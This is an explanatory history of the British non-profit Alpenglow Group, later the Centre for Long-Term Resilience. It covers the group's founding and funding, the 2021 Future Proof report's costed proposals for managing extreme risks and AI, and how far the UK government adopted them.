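# The Alpenglow Group, 2020 to 2021: how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience began

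## Founding, funders and the change of name

The Alpenglow Group was a small British non-profit that shared academic research on catastrophic threats with people in government who could act on it. Two former civil servants, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, founded it. In 2021 they renamed it the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and in June of that year they released its first large publication, which they wrote with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

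*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) used "extreme risk" for any high-impact threat with a global reach. The term covers two narrower kinds of risk. A global catastrophic risk could cause great loss of life or value across the world, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, which in 2021 meant nearly 800 million people. An existential risk could lead to human extinction or to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. The world might recover from losing a tenth of its people, but by definition it could not recover from an existential catastrophe. The broad term is more useful in Whitehall because officials can plan for a terrible pandemic without first settling whether it could cause human extinction.

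In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. In *Three lines of defence*, a paper he sent to a House of Lords committee in January 2021, he broke this down by risk, giving one in ten for artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human aims, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. He called these rough personal estimates, and nobody can check them against a track record because nothing of the kind has happened before. But they help to explain why people who took them seriously would spend their time on AI and biology. *Future Proof* gave a second, more modest reason for the same choice, which was that climate change and nuclear weapons already got far more attention from policymakers.

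Most of Alpenglow's known early money came from funders in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Alpenglow drew heavily on ideas from two university groups. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, studied the largest questions about humanity's long-run prospects. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works to understand and reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, as Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told the same Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*.

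### The founders and the board

Mercer trained as a lawyer. According to a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he helped run a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He then moved to the Department for International Development, the UK's aid ministry at the time, where he was head of external affairs and also worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office.

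Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, including the aid ministry. Her last post was as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. While there she co-founded HIPE, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes as a grassroots group that uses data and evidence to help civil servants get the most impact from their careers. Neither founder's profile mentions a background in machine learning or biology. They knew how departments work and how ministers get briefed, but they needed other people for the science.

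Sources differ on whether Alpenglow began in 2019 or 2020. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial digest of company filings, gives 11 November 2019 as the date of incorporation. The company is limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, so it has no shareholders. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)* lists the directors. Mercer was the only one for the first fifteen weeks. Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist, joined on 24 February 2020, and the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson followed on 6 March, less than three weeks before the UK's first Covid-19 lockdown. The two years are compatible, because the company was incorporated in late 2019 but did not have a full board until the spring of 2020.

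Dannreuther did not become a director until 18 December 2020, but a directorship is a legal office, so the date is weak evidence of when she started work.

Nelson was then acting co-lead of the biosecurity research group at the Future of Humanity Institute, and *Future Proof* lists her as both a contributor to its biosecurity section and a board member of the Centre. Leung also contributed to the report. This overlap made it easy for researchers to get proposals to the organisation that would promote them, but it also meant that some of the people responsible for overseeing the organisation were supplying the ideas it promoted. Leung left the board in December 2022, Nelson in May 2023 and Bowerman in February 2024.

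### How it meant to work

The clearest early account of the plan comes from a funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), which pays for projects that support effective altruism and related work. It described the aim as getting policymakers to talk with people who study "crucial considerations" about the long-run future. In effective altruism, a crucial consideration is a point that would overturn a plan if noticed. For instance, a policy that makes a dangerous technology safer might also speed up its spread.

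In practice the method had three stages. The founders first had to find researchers with something useful to tell a government. Dannreuther led on this, and both founders were also research affiliates of the Cambridge centre, which gave them initial access to researchers. Then they had to turn the research into a proposal. This was hard because a paper might conclude only that governments should watch AI progress more closely, while a department needs to know who would do the watching, where they would sit and what they would cost. The last stage was to put the proposal and its author in front of officials and politicians. *Future Proof* ends its summary by offering readers a meeting with the experts or a policy workshop. It also prices many of its proposals for the government's coming spending review, when the Treasury would decide what to fund.

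Ord's paper for the Lords committee illustrates the middle stage. He costed a biosecurity liaison officer at £193,000 a year including office space, with another £125,000 to convene people and commission papers. He had not yet priced some ideas, including a pool of free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful applications. Five months later *Future Proof* included the same idea, priced at £35 million a year. The totals for reforming risk management are almost identical, at £8.26 million in Ord's paper and £8.3 million in the report.

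Ord sent the January paper in his own name, with his Oxford affiliation. He credited the costed recommendations to experts at the two university groups and did not mention Alpenglow. The paper shares a good deal of material with *Future Proof*. Parliament therefore had the proposals before *Future Proof* came out, but the paper doesn't show who at Alpenglow, if anyone, helped to write them.

There is little other evidence from before June 2021. In its spring 2021 grant report, the EA Infrastructure Fund judged that the organisation had connected with the right researchers and policymakers and was in the "early stages" of seeing concrete results. The fund named no policy that had changed. It also mentioned that the founders had looked "a bit" into the UK's policies on global development and animal welfare, both long-standing interests of effective altruists. An encyclopedia entry of 31 May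 2021 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gave the organisation's current focus as AI, biosecurity and climate change. *Future Proof*, published a few days or weeks later, left climate change out of its main recommendations too.

The thin public record is weak evidence of how effective the group was. Conversations with officials rarely leave a public trace, so after a year a group that was very good at this work could look much the same from outside as one that was wasting its time.

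### The Infrastructure Fund's grant

The fund gave the organisation $100,000 in a round that it paid out in April 2021. It was the third-largest of the round's 26 grants, which totalled about $1.2 million. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the fund's managers, wrote the assessment and called the sum preliminary. The founders planned to expand and could use a lot more money, so the managers meant to look again in the next round if nobody else had provided it.

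Hutchinson's main worry was that research on the long-run future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations to sustain an organisation that existed to carry them to government. The worry was sensible, because connections are useful only if there is a good answer ready when a minister asks what to do. Ord's January paper is some evidence against it, since it makes dozens of proposals, many of them detailed down to the grade of the civil servant. But several of the more ambitious proposals had no cost estimates, and Ord left the details to government units that did not yet exist.

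Max Daniel, another manager at the fund, raised a deeper problem in the same report while assessing a different applicant, a project to find and improve the world's most important institutions. He suspected that in many cases nobody could say whether making a given institution better at decisions would be good for the world. He did not know, for example, whether it would help if the US Department of Defense got better at forecasting AI progress. He preferred people to work full-time on one policy area and build networks among effective altruist researchers, outside experts and policymakers, and he cited Bowerman's early work on AI policy at the careers charity 80,000 Hours as an example.

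Alpenglow fits about half of that description. It had the networks, and Bowerman was on its board. But its two founders were far from specialising. They covered AI, biosecurity, climate change and general systems for managing risk, and gave a little attention to aid and farm animals.

It is also fair to ask whether the Infrastructure Fund was the right fund to pay. Effective altruists had a separate Long-Term Future Fund for work of this kind, which they call longtermist because it gives great weight to people who will live far in the future. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the Infrastructure Fund would support a longtermist project if the applicant had chosen to apply there, if the project built infrastructure for other work, or if it spanned several causes. Hutchinson did not say which ground applied. A group that links researchers to officials could count as infrastructure, and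 the look at development and animal welfare would help with the third ground. It hardly matters which applied, because choosing to apply to the fund was enough. A donor who gave to the fund to support, say, student groups could still reasonably have been surprised by the grant.

### Jaan Tallinn and the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed much larger sums under another name, Alpenglow Group Limited. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 for general support from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a further $885,000 from him for the second half of the year. General support means that the organisation could spend the money as it saw fit. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the receiving charity for both sums.

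The "S" stands for simulation. Six advisers, whom the fund calls recommenders, took part in each round. Each estimated how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, given how much money that applicant already had. Suppose a recommender thinks that the first $300,000 for a small think tank would do a great deal of good, the next $300,000 rather less, and anything above $1 million almost none. The fund calls this declining schedule a marginal value function. The recommenders discussed their schedules with each other and revised them during the round.

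The donors similarly stated how much they valued giving each recommender another dollar to allocate, and did not have to score the applicants themselves. Software then used both sets of schedules to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and the results fed into a set of suggested grants. The donors could make final adjustments before deciding the amounts they intended to give.

The system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a million dollars for Alpenglow does not show that most of the six recommenders thought highly of it. In the first round, each recommender could also veto an applicant's place on the official list, and none vetoed Alpenglow's.

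The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists are recommendations, and the fund warned that some grants might not happen if the donors found them too difficult or slow to arrange. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a later version of the encyclopedia entry, puts the organisation's receipts from the fund at over $2.8 million by June 2022. Its footnotes lead back to the fund's own announcements for the two rounds of 2021 and one in 2022, which record what Tallinn intended to pay. The money probably arrived, since the recommenders backed the organisation again six months later and it went on to grow, but a bank statement would be better evidence.

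The same entry lists a total of $100,000 from the Infrastructure Fund up to June 2022. It also cites the Centre's 2022 annual report for more than £1 million from an unnamed private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, which is concerned with AI and synthetic biology.

### One donor and public policy

Taken at face value, the three grants listed for 2021 total $1,998,000, and 95% of that is from Tallinn. He had also co-founded the Cambridge centre where Mercer and Dannreuther were affiliates. The list for the first half of 2021 includes $145,000 from him for that centre and $171,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. If all the payments went through, Tallinn was helping to fund research on extreme risks, the organisation that took such research to officials, and a forum in Parliament where politicians could take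 it up.

The fund was open about this, and the figures are available only because it published them. Even so, one person's view of the world had a lot of influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders in the second round, acknowledged in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money had gone to organisations that openly identify with effective altruism, and that people who reject the movement's way of thinking could find the whole thing horrifying. He argued that the fund had carried out its approach unusually well by the movement's own standards, but that won't persuade people who object to those standards.

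Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the broader case in *Democratising Risk*, which is about the whole field rather than Alpenglow in particular. They argue that a "techno-utopian" approach dominates the study of existential risk. On this approach, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the enormous amount of future value it would destroy, a view that depends on a particular set of utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold. Cremer and Kemp also think the field is undemocratic because it aligns with the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risks.

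The first charge has some force against *Future Proof*, which defines existential risk to include both extinction and the destruction of humanity's "potential". Extinction is a fairly clear event, but people can disagree about what that potential is and what would count as destroying it. Ord's paper lends some support to the second charge. He told the Lords committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million towards the new risk bodies he wanted the government to set up. If the government had accepted, private donors would have helped to fund the people who set its priorities.

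Few of the proposals, however, depend on longtermist philosophy. Checking synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens is equally good or bad policy whoever paid for the report, and someone could support it simply to help prevent pandemics. Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians also endorsed *Future Proof*, and presumably they did not all share Tallinn's ethics. The donor is more likely to have influenced the choice of subjects. Many threats to Britain get too little attention, and a different donor might have paid two capable former civil servants to work on different ones.

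### The new name

Mercer and Dannreuther had changed the name by May 2021, when the Infrastructure Fund published a report on its April grants that calls the organisation the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, "previously named Alpenglow". The EA Forum entry used the new name by 31 May, and an editor added the old one on 3 June. Neither source gives a reason for the change.

The company kept its legal name and was still Alpenglow Group Limited in September 2025, according to Endole. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used that name in both of its 2021 lists, but by its 2025 round it was using the new name, judging by a row that Longterm Wiki's *Grant* reproduces. Anyone adding up the organisation's income therefore has to search for both names.

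According to Endole, the Centre had eight employees in the year to November 2023 and fifteen in the following year, which it ended with £3.84 million in the bank. Piers Millett, who had contributed to the biosecurity section of *Future Proof*, and Gabriella Overödder, a chief of staff, joined the board in November 2024. Dannreuther left the board on 31 December 2024. Mercer was still a director in September 2025.

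## The Future Proof report and its plan for managing extreme risks

Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021. Eight other researchers contributed to the sections on their own subjects: three on biosecurity, three on AI, Sam Hilton on risk management and Haydn Belfield on research funding.

The report has 19 recommendations, with four on biosecurity, five on AI, six on risk management and four on research. Ord and colleagues also used traffic-light colours to rate how much attention government was already giving each area. Green meant that an area was an extensive focus of policy, amber that it got some attention, and red that government almost entirely neglected it. Biosecurity got the lowest rating, between amber and red. AI and risk management were amber, and research was between green and amber. The ratings are Ord and colleagues' own judgements, and the report gives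 no scoring method.

### The case for acting in 2021

Covid-19 was the obvious reason for the report's timing. Ord and colleagues compared the public mood to an immune response, which protects people for a while and then fades, and they wanted new institutions in place before the mood faded.

The report's costed proposals also came at a good time, because officials would soon have to write three relevant government documents. In March 2021 the Integrated Review, which covered security, defence, development and foreign policy, had promised a national resilience strategy within the year. Outside experts were reviewing the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of threats and hazards, and the Treasury had a spending review coming.

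*Future Proof* starts its argument with Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe, then claims that new technology will keep increasing the risk unless governments act. But its plan for risk management doesn't depend much on the estimate, because someone who put the risk at one in six hundred could still agree that Britain was bad at preparing for rare disasters.

The evidence for that weaker claim is fairly good. The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to 100 deaths. Lord Arbuthnot reminded the House of Lords of this estimate in a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By then the Covid-19 death toll had reached about 211,000. He also recalled a senior official saying that other governments saw the British assessment as a gold standard.

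*Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) gave an older example. The government added volcanic ash to its list of risks only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was evidence from the 1700s that such an event was likely. In both cases officials had relied too heavily on recent experience. They had a plan for pandemic influenza, but it did not include a lockdown.

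Still, the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks. It had a different kind of pandemic in mind from the one that came, and a new institution could make the same mistake.

### The three lines of defence

Ord and colleagues wanted Whitehall to adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks and other companies use so that people don't assess their own work. In a bank, the team that makes loans is responsible for the risk that borrowers won't repay. A separate risk department checks how the team manages that risk, and auditors check both.

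Government departments would form the first line. Each would take on the extreme risks closest to its work, and a Risk Ownership Unit of two to six civil servants would manage them day to day. Ord proposed eight such units. One might sit in the business department and prepare the electrical grid for solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyber attacks. The minister would stay accountable for the risk, and the centre of government would check the department's plans. Ord and colleagues thought that departments already handled ordinary risks quite well and extreme ones much less well. This is plausible, because an official responsible for both floods and solar storms will probably spend most weeks on floods.

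The second line would be an Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer. It would receive the departments' plans, judge whether they were good enough and help departments that lacked expertise. The Chief Risk Officer could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The Office would also assess how likely each risk was and how vulnerable the country was to it. Assessing vulnerability is useful for rare events because their likelihood is hard to estimate, whereas officials can find out whether the grid could restart after a long blackout. Future Proof identified nobody who already had the job of checking plans across government, so a pandemic plan that left out lockdowns could go unchanged for years without anyone having a duty to object.

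The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and accountable to Parliament. Its staff would have clearance to see confidential material. They would make their own assessments of extreme risks, audit departments, point out risks that no minister was responsible for, and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer. An endowment would ideally fund the institute, so that a future Treasury couldn't cut the budget of a body that had criticised it. No public body worked only on extreme risks at the time. Future Proof cited Switzerland as a country that gets a second opinion from an independent institute.

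All of this is small by government standards. Ord's staffing tables list 24 people in the eight units, 11 in the Office and 13 in the Institute, at a total cost of £4.12 million a year.

Ord and colleagues anticipated the complaint that three new layers would create silos. They replied that Britain's main problem was a lack of clear accountability, and that poor coordination mattered less. Without a Chief Risk Officer, nobody is responsible for extreme risks as a whole, and urgent business pushes them aside. They also proposed an Oversight Committee to bring the three lines together, with the Chief Risk Officer reporting to its chair. A lighter option was to give the third line's work to the National Audit Office, which already audits government spending, but this would lose the Institute's specialist knowledge.

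The committee may help with silos, but it would create another problem if the head of the Institute chaired it, as Future Proof suggested. The head of the Institute would then be both auditor and one of the bosses of the person being audited, who would also have to carry out the auditor's recommendations. Future Proof's other suggestion, a parliamentarian as chair, is better.

The second line also poses a difficulty. In his evidence to the Lords in January, Ord had asked for a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, and *Future Proof* changed the title to Chief Risk Officer. Under either title, an official would hold ministers to account, whereas in Britain officials normally answer to ministers. The plan could work only with strong backing from the prime minister of the day.

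The other cross-cutting proposals were more modest or much further off. Ord and colleagues wanted a permanent red team (a group that looks for weaknesses by acting out attacks and disasters) and more research into long-term forecasting. They asked the Treasury to lower its 3.5% discount rate, at which £100 of harm thirty years away counts as about £36 today. They also wanted a study of the electrical grid and an international treaty on risks to the future of humanity.

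### What the plan would cost

Ten of the 19 proposals have a price. Nine of them would together cost £53.4 million a year, including £35 million for AI computing power. The tenth is a one-off £3 million prize for a diagnostic technology. Ord and colleagues did not publish the £53.4 million total or the calculation below, which only combines their numbers.

Future Proof measured the cost of Covid-19 by the £339 billion rise in the official forecast of the 2020/21 deficit, from £55 billion to £394 billion. If the package's only benefit were to make another loss of that size less likely, it would break even by cutting the yearly chance by £53.4 million divided by £339 billion, or about 0.016 percentage points. For example, it would have to reduce a 1% yearly chance to 0.984%.

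Almost any cheap programme looks like a bargain next to a loss of £339 billion. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether 48 officials and a pool of computer chips would reduce the chance of such a loss at all, which is harder to establish. Nearly two-thirds of the money would go on AI computing, which would do little to prevent another loss like the one from Covid-19.

The numbers have problems of their own:

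- Nine proposals have no price. They include more research on AI safety and biosecurity, which could cost more than everything else combined.
- The total seems to count about £4 million twice. The £8.3 million for risk management appears to include a £4.14 million pot that Ord set aside for AI, biosecurity and defence projects, and *Future Proof* prices most of those projects again separately.
- Ord's working paper prices a new safety authority for defence software at £538,000 a year. In *Future Proof* it costs £5 million, with no explanation of the difference.
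- A change in a deficit forecast isn't a measure of what the pandemic cost society. It leaves out deaths and lost schooling, and it includes money that the government paid to people who then had it to spend.

If the plan worked even slightly, it would be worth the money whether the institutions cost £49 million or £53 million. The case for it depends much more on whether they would work than on that difference in cost.

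### Reception and criticism

Early coverage was favourable. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer*, published three days after the report, recommended it to leaders around the world and picked out the Chief Risk Officer as its most important idea. The science writer Tom Chivers also supported the plan. Chivers (2021) put its cost at less than £50 million a year, and his main suggestion was that the authors could do more to bring Britain's academic experts into government. He had already written a book partly about existential risk, so he was sympathetic to the report's concerns from the start.

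The report also carried endorsements, including from the former Cabinet minister Sir Oliver Letwin, the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse and Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's national security committee. Neville-Jones called the cost of many of the changes a "rounding error" in any spending review. Lord Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher there, also endorsed it. These endorsements suggest access to politicians, but they are weaker evidence that the proposals are right.

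The most serious criticism came at the end of the year in *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's attack on the field. They objected that Ord's book had recommended research into making advanced AI safe instead of recommending that it be delayed, stopped or put under democratic control, and that *Future Proof* had repeated this advice to British policymakers. They also named the Centre as one way prominent scholars of existential risk were getting their advice into government.

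*Future Proof* does not propose slowing AI development in general, although it would keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. In biology, Ord and colleagues wanted more caution before scientists do experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They added that risky AI research deserved "similar caution", but only in one sentence of the 50-page report, and they made no recommendation based on it.

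*Future Proof* would require the Office of Risk Management to assess vulnerability regularly, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field studies hazards and neglects vulnerability applies much less to this report.

Their worry about elites fits the plan better. Ord told the Lords committee that about 20 top experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the proposed bodies. If some of them had joined, a small community would have designed the institutions, helped to pay for them and supplied some of the staff. Accountability to Parliament would be a partial safeguard, but ordinary citizens have almost no role in the plan. Neither Ord nor the Centre appears to have published a reply.

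### What the government did next

Ord had sent his January paper to the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning. It received 99 written submissions and heard from 85 witnesses, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre whose founding head sat on the committee.

Rees and Browne were also members of the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The committee called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience and a Government Chief Risk Officer, which is similar to the second line of defence, and for an independent audit of the government's work, which is similar to the third. *Future Proof* had used the title Chief Risk Officer three weeks before the committee's last hearing, though Ord's own evidence had not. The title is so common in business that the committee could easily have found it elsewhere.

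Senior officials disliked the idea. At a hearing in January 2022, covered in Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*, Alex Chisholm, the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office, said that the post could blur accountability and encourage departments to shift responsibility onto others. *Future Proof* predicted the opposite. Chisholm had a point about the wording, since the proposed Chief Risk Officer would have "overall responsibility" for managing risk while ministers remained accountable for the risks in their departments.

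In a joint paper the next month, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) offered an answer. They compared the Chief Risk Officer to a conductor, whom nobody expects to play the solos as well. Departments would still own their risks, and the officer would make sure that they managed them. Their explanation is clearer than the original. They also reported that people across Whitehall were already exploring the three lines of defence.

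In March the Cabinet Office (2022) accepted many of the peers' recommendations and promised to consider others. MPs then renewed the call for a Chief Risk Officer, warning in a report that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of the risks (quoted in Civil Service World, *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*). The government's Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a Head of Resilience, a weaker post whose holder would promote standards and good practice.

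In July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry under Baroness Hallett called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country and assess how ready the country was. This gave the third line of defence new support, though Hallett had reached the idea through her own long investigation. She disagreed with *Future Proof* about the first line, and wanted the Cabinet Office to take charge of the largest emergencies instead of a single lead department. *Future Proof* had proposed strengthening the departments.

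The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. In a debate that month, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, a peer said the plan implied that lead departments would continue, and asked whether ministers had rejected Hallett's recommendation. So four years after *Future Proof*, departments still did much of the planning, the Cabinet Office had a weak version of the second line, and there was no third line. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists a 2026 implementation report on the plan in its references.

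### How much credit the Centre can take

A fair way to judge the Centre's influence on a policy is to compare what it requested with what the government then did, and to check whether anyone else credits the Centre. Because so much of the Centre's work was private, a lack of outside credit doesn't show whether it had influence.

The Centre has reportedly claimed some credit for the longer time horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment, which used to cover only two years, and it did ask for the change. *Future Proof* criticised the assessment for tending to leave out future risks, and in February 2022 Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer asked for a horizon "well beyond two years". The government then extended the horizon for some risks. The 2023 public register covered accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious attacks still over two.

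Outside credit is harder to find. The peers had criticised the two-year limit in December 2021, two months before the joint paper, and the external review of the assessment was under way before *Future Proof* came out. The Cabinet Office wrote that it had identified many of the committee's improvements separately, through internal reviews and a National Audit Office report. A minister who praised the Lords report in 2023 named Rees as its father, "or perhaps grandfather", in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The closest thing to public recognition came in July 2021 from Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer quote her as saying that government should follow the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar organisations.

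The Centre was therefore one of several groups pushing in the same direction, and the horizon might well have changed without it.

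## The early work on artificial intelligence

Three researchers contributed to the AI section of *Future Proof*. Jess Whittlestone worked on AI ethics and policy at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Markus Anderljung was a project manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Jade Leung, who also sat on the board, advised the AI company OpenAI on governance and policy. The section on research funding, which was Haydn Belfield's subject, includes two more AI proposals, and the section on risk management includes another.

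Nearly all of these proposals concerned what the British state should know, what it should pay for and how it should run its own systems. None would have put a legal duty on the companies building AI. Leung's employer was one of those companies, but the omission was normal at the time. The European Union did not propose its AI Act until April 2021.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

Ord and colleagues divided the risks from AI into three kinds, citing an article on the legal site Lawfare that uses the same division. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance by making realistic fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car crashes because it misinterprets its surroundings. Structural risks come from the way AI changes incentives across society. Widespread use could lock in old patterns of discrimination,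 put many people out of work quickly, or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

A separate category for structural risks is useful because a regulator who looks only for a culprit or a faulty product will miss them. But the examples are an odd fit for a report on extreme risks, since a car crash isn't a threat with global reach and a fake video of a politician usually isn't either. Ord and colleagues thought that even the AI of 2021 could contribute to an extreme risk if people used it widely enough, and they mentioned that accidents would matter more in energy systems. They didn't explain how this could lead to a global disaster.

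They wrote that a survey of hundreds of scientists had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, but they did not cite the survey. They saw no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, and argued that an AI that capable would be an extreme risk if its goals differed from those of humans. By November 2026, forecasts had shortened considerably. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

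### Keeping up with the technology

Ord and colleagues worried that the government would always react late, because it had little capacity of its own to follow AI research. They wanted a team, costing £600,000 a year, to develop measures of AI progress and its effects on society, and to pay outside researchers to work on forecasting. The team could be a new body or an enlarged part of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI.

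The UK government took up the idea quickly, at least on paper. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, promised a "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring AI progress and included a plan to set up horizon scanning on AI safety within six months.

The larger change came in November 2023, when the government opened the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test the leading companies' models, sometimes before release, and publish findings on how fast the models' abilities are growing. The institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, more than 160 times the yearly cost of the proposal in *Future Proof*. The government adopted that proposal but went far beyond it, building a laboratory rather than a small team to keep track of other people's research.

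Officials also lacked the technical knowledge to judge AI systems for themselves. *Future Proof* proposed spending £1.5 million a year on a scheme to put experts in Parliament and the civil service, modelled on TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress. Ord and colleagues also wanted permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, a fund to help agencies pay specialist salaries, and scholarships for civil servants to study AI, much as the Treasury already paid for some officials to study economics.

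In its 2021 strategy, the UK government promised only to evaluate its existing technical expertise. The AI Security Institute later did much of the hiring and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so the proposal was partly adopted. Having these specialists in one place is useful for testing models, but a Home Office official about to buy a flawed system may never meet one of them, and the institute was not set up to place advisers with MPs. According to its EA Forum entry, the Centre has taken on some of this work itself by helping to place experts in government.

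### Nuclear weapons

Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. They pointed to the long history of near misses, in which false alarms or misunderstandings could have started a nuclear war. They thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely without matching benefits.

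The proposal had three parts and no stated cost. First, someone at the Ministry of Defence would work out how Britain could make a credible promise, and Britain would then make it. Second, the government would publicly rule out cyber operations, including spying, against the nuclear command systems of countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Third, it would try to persuade other countries to adopt the same rule about AI, perhaps through a multilateral agreement.

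The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promised to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This promise is weaker than the one in *Future Proof* because it allows AI in the systems that support the decision. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a prime minister had ten minutes to respond, the prime minister would still be in control but would be relying on the software for nearly everything they knew about the situation.

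A joint statement by Britain, France and the United States in July 2022 came closer to the proposal. They committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This did not ban AI, so the British government adopted the proposal only in part. The statement also did not cover cyber operations, which was always the part least likely to be adopted, because countries want to know about each other's nuclear forces and outsiders could not easily check whether Britain had stopped using cyber operations to find out.

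### The definition of an autonomous weapon

The Ministry of Defence set out its own definition of an autonomous system in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft. The system had to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also had to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, and then act to bring about the desired result. Ord and colleagues called this standard so high that it was "almost meaningless", because it required something close to human-level intelligence and no system then in research or development could meet it.

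A munition that circles over an area and attacks any radar it detects isn't autonomous under the Ministry's definition, because it does not understand anybody's intentions. Britain could therefore have promised never to build autonomous weapons while building ones that many other governments would call autonomous. The definition also made negotiations at the United Nations harder, because British diplomats meant something different by the word from everyone else. Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry to adopt a definition like those of other governments and international organisations.

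*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence policy that accompanied the defence strategy, dropped the test of understanding. It instead rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This test is much better, because a real weapon could fail it. But the Ministry allowed this involvement to consist of setting a system's limits in advance. Its example was that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles might need defences that fire faster than a person could react.

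The example is reasonable, but the same wording could cover a drone that someone launches with a list of permitted targets and a map. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what "context-appropriate" means, which the Ministry planned to decide case by case. It argued that countries would struggle to agree on technical definitions of full or partial autonomy, and that any definition might soon be out of date or easy to get around. It preferred to build agreement on how to use such weapons. The Ministry had fixed the worst fault in its old definition, but had not adopted the shared definition that *Future Proof* had asked for.

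### Testing and defence software

*Future Proof* proposed stress-testing computer and AI systems at every stage from development to just before retirement, at a cost of £200,000 a year. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware, try to trick the staff, and design environments meant to confuse the AI. Military exercises would include similar attacks. Ord and colleagues stressed that testers needed a reason to report problems, since the people who have built or bought a system usually have reasons to play them down. The budget looks far too low. It might pay for two or three specialists to set standards, but they could not repeatedly attack every important system in the armed forces.

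The UK Ministry of Defence accepted the principle in 2022. It required AI systems to be reliable, robust and secure, and wanted regular reviews and tests as the systems learned or moved to new settings. It did not commit to using the dedicated attackers that Ord and colleagues had described, so the government adopted this proposal in part too.

The most expensive defence proposal was a Defence Software Safety Authority, at £5 million a year. The Defence Safety Authority already had separate regulators for areas such as explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. Ord and colleagues wanted another for defence systems that use AI, with staff who could judge the limits of a new system before the armed forces relied on it. The new regulator would work under new rules, set out in a Joint Service Publication, and senior officials would be responsible for errors in buying such systems.

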